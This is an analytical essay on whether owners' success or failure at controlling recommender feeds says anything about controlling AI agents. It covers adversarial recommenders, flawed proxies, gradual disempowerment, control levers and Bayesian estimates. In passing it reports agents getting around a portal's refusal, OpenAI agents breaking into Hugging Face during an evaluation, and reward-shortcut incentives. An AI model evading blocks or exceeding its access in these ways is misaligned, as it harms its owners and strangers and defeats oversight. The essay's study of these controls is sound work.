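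In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook argues that recommenders can harm users as an adversary would. He rates a video recommender that is rewarded for watch time on eight dimensions of agency. It scores high on pursuing a goal and fairly high on learning and flexibility, but it scores low on acting without a prompt and has no body. People notice agents partly by their bodies and unprompted movements, so users don't recognise the recommender as an agent and are less careful with it than they would be with a pushy salesman.

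A system is *adversarial* towards a person, in his definition, if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on her acting against her considered goals, such as her health or career. The system needs no intention to harm. Crook then gives four conditions under which its mix of agent-like and tool-like features helps explain a harm:

1. The person suffers harm from acting against her considered goals while using the system.
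2. The system is adversarial in the sense above.
3. The harm would have been less without the system's agent-like abilities.
4. The harm would have been less if she had recognised the system as an agent.

He argues that excessive use of video and social media plausibly meets all four. The second condition holds only in part. If a user planned to watch for 30 minutes and stays for 90, her watch time includes all 90 minutes, but only 60 of them go against her plan. Watch time also rises when she happily watches a film she chose.

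The experiment by Guess and colleagues gives the third condition some support, because people spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. That shows ranking increases use, but spending less time does not necessarily mean less harm. Crook calls the fourth condition the most contentious. He relies on studies in which people reacted differently to a system when researchers described it differently, and considers them only suggestive. An experiment could test the fourth condition by telling some users that the system pursues a goal and measuring whether they use it less.

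The possible harm is large. Meta (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had agreed in August to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle litigation with 52 attorneys general over teen mental health and social media. The settlement shows that a fixed action set doesn't keep the stakes low, though it is not a finding that ranking caused the harm.

By Crook's argument, a feed's owner looks more like an agent's owner in one respect. If the harm comes from four hours of viewing, checking each video won't prevent it, because no single video causes it. The owner has to change the objective or limit viewing time.

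But rankers still differ from agents despite this argument. Crook himself notes that a recommender can't expand the types of action it can take. It influences people only through one screen, so its owner can stop the feed after an hour or turn it off at midnight. An agent with e-mail and a payment card can act in many places, and the owner may not know all of them. A feed also has effects only when a person acts on what it shows. People may do so without much thought, especially young teenagers, but they can still ignore a post.

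That protection disappears if the user is a program. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, Sun (2026) expects people to send their own agents to shops, where an agent would read the ranked list and buy something. The shop's ranker and catalogue would be the same, but the ranking could lead to a purchase without anyone seeing the list. Sun also warns that sellers may write product data to manipulate these agents. Sun expects video, music and news feeds to keep serving people, because an agent can't enjoy a song on someone's behalf.

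### Kind or degree?

The cases don't line up in a single row from ranker to agent, as this comparison shows.

| System | Can the owner list the actions? | Is there one scale? | Can the owner check before the choice? | Do direct effects stay in the app? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender that writes item codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video generated for each viewer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advertisements written during a campaign | No | Yes | Only if the system writes them ahead | No |
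| Refund assistant with prepared replies | Yes | No | The amount, but not whether it is deserved | No |
| Refund assistant that writes replies | No | No | No | No |
| Ranker whose list a buying agent reads | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The video feed and the refund assistant with prepared replies have each lost two properties, but not the same two. The video feed's owner needs a better check on content, while the refund assistant's owner needs a cap and a way to recover money. Calling one system "more agentic" would not help either owner choose these controls.

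As whole systems, rankers and agents therefore differ by degree, on more than one scale. The distinction is sharper for a single action, because it depends on whether the owner could check the finished item, or parts that settle whether it is safe, before the system chose it. The owner can do this for a post but not for an e-mail that the model has yet to write. The boundary is still somewhat blurred, since two harmless parts of an advertisement can mislead in combination and the owner may have to check all 240 versions. If there are too many combinations to check and checking the parts isn't enough, the owner has to rely on limits, checks after the model has written something, and the ability to undo actions.

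## How much does evidence from platforms say about control of agents?

People may be tempted to judge agents by rankers, which have a much longer record. The comparison predates today's agents. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon urged people who worry about advanced AI to work on recommenders first. Later writers have treated feeds as an early warning, or as an exception to a mostly hopeful pattern.

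### Recommenders as a rehearsal

Vendrov and Nixon thought that improving a feed shared several technical problems with the harder task of aligning *artificial general intelligence*, which means getting a future system with broad human-level abilities to act as people want. Both kinds of system have to work out what people value from limited human feedback, find a way to explain their choices to users, and withstand manipulation. Facebook and Google already faced intelligence agencies trying to sway elections and companies trying to raise their search rankings, and Vendrov and Nixon doubted that any laboratory could provide a better test of resistance to manipulation.

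Researchers would also get answers sooner by working on feeds, because an idea that fails with real users fails quickly and in public. Facebook's users spent about a billion hours a day on the site in 2017, while much research on AI safety took place in small simulated worlds, such as a grid where a program moves between squares.

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem, though they could imagine worlds where the share was 0.1% or 90%. Vendrov had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. With a range that wide, the guess is better read as a claim that the work would help than as an estimate of how much.

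They also described how success could do harm by creating what they called *false confidence*. If recommenders became reliable and well liked, people might become less wary of AI and hand it more decisions. If the methods that worked on recommenders then failed on more capable systems, the earlier success would have made things worse. A shop could make this mistake on a small scale by giving its AI party planner the company's credit card because the shop's product recommender has never caused trouble.

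One part of the case for studying feeds has weakened since 2019. Feeds then had by far the most users of any AI system, so they were the obvious place to look for quick feedback. The public now uses agents to send messages and buy things, and researchers can study those agents directly.

### Do recommenders plan?

In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained why he expected work on recommender systems to bring little benefit for AI alignment. He thought that anyone who wanted to solve alignment should work on it directly. He also saw a difference in kind, because in his view the core of the problem is a system that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations its designers had not seen before, and recommenders do neither.

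Vendrov replied that some recommenders, those trained by reinforcement learning, are capable of "complex novel sequences of actions towards an objective". They are a small but growing share. They also constantly meet new situations because the world keeps changing. Shah asked how he knew. To Shah, most systems trained this way seemed to repeat what had worked before, with possible exceptions only in the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go.

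The disagreement is about how deployed recommenders behave, which their owners could investigate much more easily than either man could. Suppose Vendrov is right, and an owner rewards a ranker for what a user does over a month instead of for the next click. The ranker might learn to show a teenager mild fitness videos first, because viewers who start there later watch more of the extreme dieting videos. The owner can check every video in advance but not every sequence of videos, since 20 choices in a row from 1,000 videos allow 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences. Platforms would then have some evidence about controlling systems that plan, but only systems that plan by choosing from a fixed set of items.

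If Shah is right, platforms provide almost no evidence about control of agents. When a filter removes a feed ranker's top post, the ranker shows the next one. OpenAI's agent found a way around the block when the Medicare portal refused it information. Feed owners have never had to design a filter against evasion by their own ranker, but they have designed many against spammers and foreign governments. The manipulation problem that Vendrov and Nixon listed first may therefore be the most useful part of the evidence from platforms. But these attackers are outside the company, and the owner can block their accounts without switching off its own product.

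Shah also questioned the evidence that recommenders harm anyone. He took four links to be the post's whole evidence of a problem. Two were news articles, and he thought another was unrelated to the claim it was cited for. He was not convinced either way about whether recommenders caused a major problem. Vendrov agreed, writing that he had come to the same view over the past year. In October 2021 he added a note to the top of the post calling the evidence of concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". He kept the main argument, which he thought did not strongly depend on those harms.

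The concession matters because many people cite the state of social media as proof that companies can't control their algorithms. If the harm is uncertain, it is also uncertain whether companies have failed to control their algorithms. The experiments published since then suggest small effects on attitudes, larger than Shah had seen evidence for but much smaller than the original post implied.

### An early case of losing influence

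Feeds have a different role in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, so the pressure to serve people weakens as AI replaces those contributions.

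Recommenders are a small, existing example of delegation, since people already let product recommendation algorithms make some choices for them. Society learned the dangers of social media algorithms slowly and painfully, and will have less time to learn those of subtler systems. Testing and recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive, and creators tailor their work to what the algorithms promote and to their quirks, as they may one day tailor it to audiences of AI systems.

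The last example fits what publishers did after Facebook changed its weights in 2018. But none of the examples requires an owner to lose control of its system. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the drift can happen while every AI system does exactly what its instructions specify. Vendrov and Nixon had a related worry, that a company able to turn anger down in its feed could also turn it up. Feeds are therefore better evidence that owners' control may not serve everyone else than that owners will lose control.

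Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out resistance. He argues that the feedback in them always makes the danger worse, while people look on as their influence disappears. As counterexamples, he cites English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters who recently went on strike over the use of AI. He also expects the same technology to take different paths in the United States, China and the European Union because of their institutions.

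Jedlička doesn't discuss recommenders, but their history is a rough test of his objection. Facebook's own staff, a whistleblower and 52 attorneys general did resist, but the resistance was slow. He accepts that some risks become visible only after a technology is deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels, and that a gradual loss of influence could continue for a long time before any revolt.

### Agents as ordinary software

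In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw their lessons mainly from other kinds of software and machinery. They reject the idea that the only options are to trust a model to behave well or to have a person approve everything it does. They think that requiring approval for everything either leads the person to approve actions without checking them or makes the product lose to a less careful competitor.

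Between those extremes they see many established methods. Least privilege and access controls come from computer security, circuit breakers from hazardous-systems engineering, and reversible actions from user interface design. They add audits, live monitoring and simpler AI systems that check more capable ones. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. One that halted the party planner after 20 orders in an hour would have caught a version that ordered every cake twice on a busy morning, but not one that ordered a few wrong cakes.

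Their optimism depends on AI systems not being meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. In that case they call control "much more tractable," especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. They also expect each system to work reliably on less critical tasks before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

The evidence on agents supports part of this. A limit on an account's permissions applies to any program that uses the account, though owners often don't use such limits. The expectation of gradual trust is complicated by one case, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when a system is supposed to show that it can be trusted.

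In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the more general objection that Narayanan and Kapoor go from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies, which doesn't follow. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for access controls, which rests on how the controls work. It applies more strongly to the hope that old methods will be enough. Ordinary accounting software doesn't look for gaps in its own restrictions, so decades of restricting it successfully are little evidence that the same methods will work on a program that sometimes does.

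Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). According to the Berkman Klein Center, the paper proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An owner needs both figures. Suppose two versions of the planner each complete 90 tasks out of 100. If one always fails on orders with a nut allergy, the owner can send those orders to a person, but if the other fails at random, the owner can't tell in advance which tasks to send.

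Narayanan and Kapoor expect that badly controlled AI will usually make too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars as support. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, they think market forces fell short. Companies arguably gave too little weight to safety, and TikTok's success pushed its rivals towards feeds with more recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor's main explanation for the difference is that a crash is easy to trace to the car, whereas a teenager's unhappiness is hard to trace to a feed. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

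An agent's failures probably divide in the same way, even within one shop. If the planner deletes the customer database, the shop knows which program did it and pays for the repair. If the planner e-mails a customer's address to the wrong bakery and a burglar uses it months later, nobody will connect the burglary to the e-mail. The owner has good commercial reasons to prevent the first failure but weak ones to prevent the second, which may be worse.

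### What each lever assumes

To learn from a platform's success, an owner has to ask why a control worked there and whether that reason also applies to an agent. The table lists the assumption behind each control and the parts of an agent's work where that assumption holds.

| Lever | What it assumes | Where it holds for agents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | One scale compares all actions, and the system can't alter the count | Choosing among fixed options, such as five support teams | Work in which the agent can write code or hide a shortcut |
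| Ruling out actions | The owner can check an item before the system chooses it | Tools, recipients, spending limits | The content of messages and programs |
| Testing on old logs | The log covers what a new version will do | Single choices from a short list | Composed messages, and every step that depends on a reply |
| Undoing | Direct effects stay in the owner's app | Files, drafts, databases with backups | Payments, promises, anything a stranger has read |

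YouTube reported a 70% fall in American watch time for borderline videos, but that figure doesn't help the party shop predict how many misleading e-mails it could catch with the same method. The shop could train a model on people's judgments, as YouTube did, and it might catch many bad e-mails. But YouTube's models rate a video once, and YouTube uses that rating for every viewer. The shop's model would have to judge each e-mail in the seconds before it goes out, and would need to know what the customer had agreed to.

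Failures on platforms often carry over to agents better than successes do. Facebook's demotions failed because they set a limited penalty against an unlimited reward, and the same problem arises in any system that does this. If a developer gives a coding agent one point for every test it passes and takes off 50 points for a forbidden shortcut, the shortcut raises the agent's score whenever it adds more than 50 passed tests. An employee who can widen an agent's permissions could also abuse that power, as some TikTok staff did with heating.

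This suggests that successes on platforms tend to depend on the list of posts, which agents lack, while failures tend to depend on things that agents and rankers share.

### What carries over without a list

Flawed proxies are the clearest example of a platform problem that agents share. Shah, in his exchange with Vendrov, imagined a company that tries to do better than counting clicks by collecting thousands of careful judgments about which posts people are glad to have seen, then training a model to predict them. The model gives high ratings to posts that encourage suicide, which none of the examples covered, and the feed starts recommending them. A developer who trains an agent on people's ratings of its work runs the same risk, and an agent can encounter more situations that the ratings never covered than a feed can.

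Commercial pressure doesn't depend on the action space either. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that let AI decide. Feeds are a partial precedent, since platforms changed how much they recommended in response to a rival's success. With agents, the pressure acts directly on the controls. A planner that asks permission before sending each message is slower and more annoying to use, so an owner who removes that step quickly gains customers.

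Controls also fail when people don't use them. Vendrov and Nixon noted that Facebook let people rank particular friends higher, but setting this up took so much effort that almost nobody did it. A commenter on their post who worked on Netflix's recommender agreed that user controls often fail for this reason, and said only a small fraction of viewers rate anything. An agent's permission settings take the same kind of effort. Most people will presumably keep the default, so whoever chooses it has most of the control. Someone who does change a setting may choose the one that stops the agent from asking questions, as Matt Robb did before Muse sold his keyboard.

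The same commenter worked on a recommender but didn't know what it would mean for one to be aligned with its users, or how to measure it. People surely preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, but that is a low bar, and another reader doubted that YouTube's suggestions met even that. A film recommendation has no correct answer to check it against, whereas the owner of the party-planning agent can check whether it ordered a gluten-free cake for Saturday. For tasks like this, an agent's owner can recognise failure more easily than a feed's owner can.

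### How far the record should move a belief

The following example uses invented probabilities to show how strongly evidence from rankers supports the claim, C, that owners can control agents. Suppose someone starts undecided, giving C a probability of 0.5. Let S be the observation that owners have controlled their rankers.

Rankers are easier to control. If owners can control agents, they can almost certainly control rankers too, so let the probability of S be 0.95 in that case. If owners can't control agents, they may still manage rankers, because rankers choose from a list, so let it be 0.80. Bayes' rule gives the probability of C after observing S:

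P(C | S) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

Success with rankers moves the belief from 0.50 to 0.54. The observation was likely either way, so it barely separates the two cases. Failure has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20 and gives

P(C | not S) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.125 = 0.20

Controlling a ranking system is easier than controlling an agent, so an owner who fails at the first will probably fail at the second. Seeing that failure therefore greatly lowers the estimated probability that the owner can control an agent. The probability of seeing it was only 0.125 beforehand.

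Successes at YouTube, Facebook and Instagram share a cause, since all three choose from posts they can check. After the first success, the others add little evidence. If ten successes were independent, each would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and together they would raise the probability from 0.50 to about 0.85. Someone who counted them this way could become too confident even if the record of successes was long and entirely accurate.

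### Did owners fail, or not try?

The large drop to 0.20 is the more striking half of the example, but it is also easier to misuse because it depends on the assumption that the owner of a badly behaved feed tried to control it and failed. The owner may instead have been content with the feed.

Vendrov and Nixon gave reasons to expect this. They estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders worldwide, but probably fewer than 100 worked full-time on serving users' values instead of raising engagement. They argued that companies hadn't already solved such a valuable problem because the work is hard and much of the benefit goes to society rather than the company that pays for it.

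Suppose owners try to fix a feed only half the time, whether or not agents are controllable, and that a feed stays bad whenever they don't try. If owners can control agents, the probability of a bad feed is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. If they can't, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. Seeing a bad feed now lowers the belief that owners can control agents from 0.50 to 0.525/1.125, or about 0.47.

The example also assumes that anyone able to control agents could almost certainly control rankers. But agents have controls that rankers lack, such as written instructions and a person's approval before an action. So some owners might manage agents and still struggle with feeds, whose effects build up over months of scrolling. We can allow for this by raising the chance of failing with rankers, given that agents are controllable, from 0.05 to 0.15.

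| Assumptions | Belief after a well-controlled feed | Belief after a bad feed |
|---|---|---|
| Owners always try, and rankers are nearly always easier | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Owners try half the time | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Agents have extra levers | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Both changes | 0.52 | 0.49 |

With both changes, neither kind of evidence from feeds moves the belief by more than about two percentage points. The apparently strong asymmetry came almost entirely from assuming that a bad feed shows inability.

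The platform record suggests the changes are reasonable. When owners decided to change what a feed showed, they usually succeeded. The failed demotions are the main exception, and a cap on scores could have fixed them. Changing the weight on the angry reaction was easy, but Facebook took 14 months to stop rewarding it, mainly because managers hesitated.

That delay is weak evidence about what owners can do, but it may be better evidence about what they will do. Suppose that an owner who would keep its agents under control has a 30% chance of leaving a known fault in its feed for a year, that an owner who wouldn't has a 60% chance, and that we initially think both kinds of owner are equally likely. Seeing a company leave such a fault then lowers the probability that it will control its agents from 0.50 to 0.15/0.45, or about 0.33. Evidence about what owners will do also carries over from feeds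 to agents more easily than evidence about what they can do, because the same managers, budgets and competitors may be involved whether the system chooses posts or writes e-mails.

Evidence from platforms still doesn't automatically apply to agents. A company that tolerated anger in its feed may act quickly when an agent spends the company's own money, because the anger harmed other people and cost the company little. The feed is a closer precedent for agents whose mistakes harm strangers, such as the buyer who went to Robb's door.
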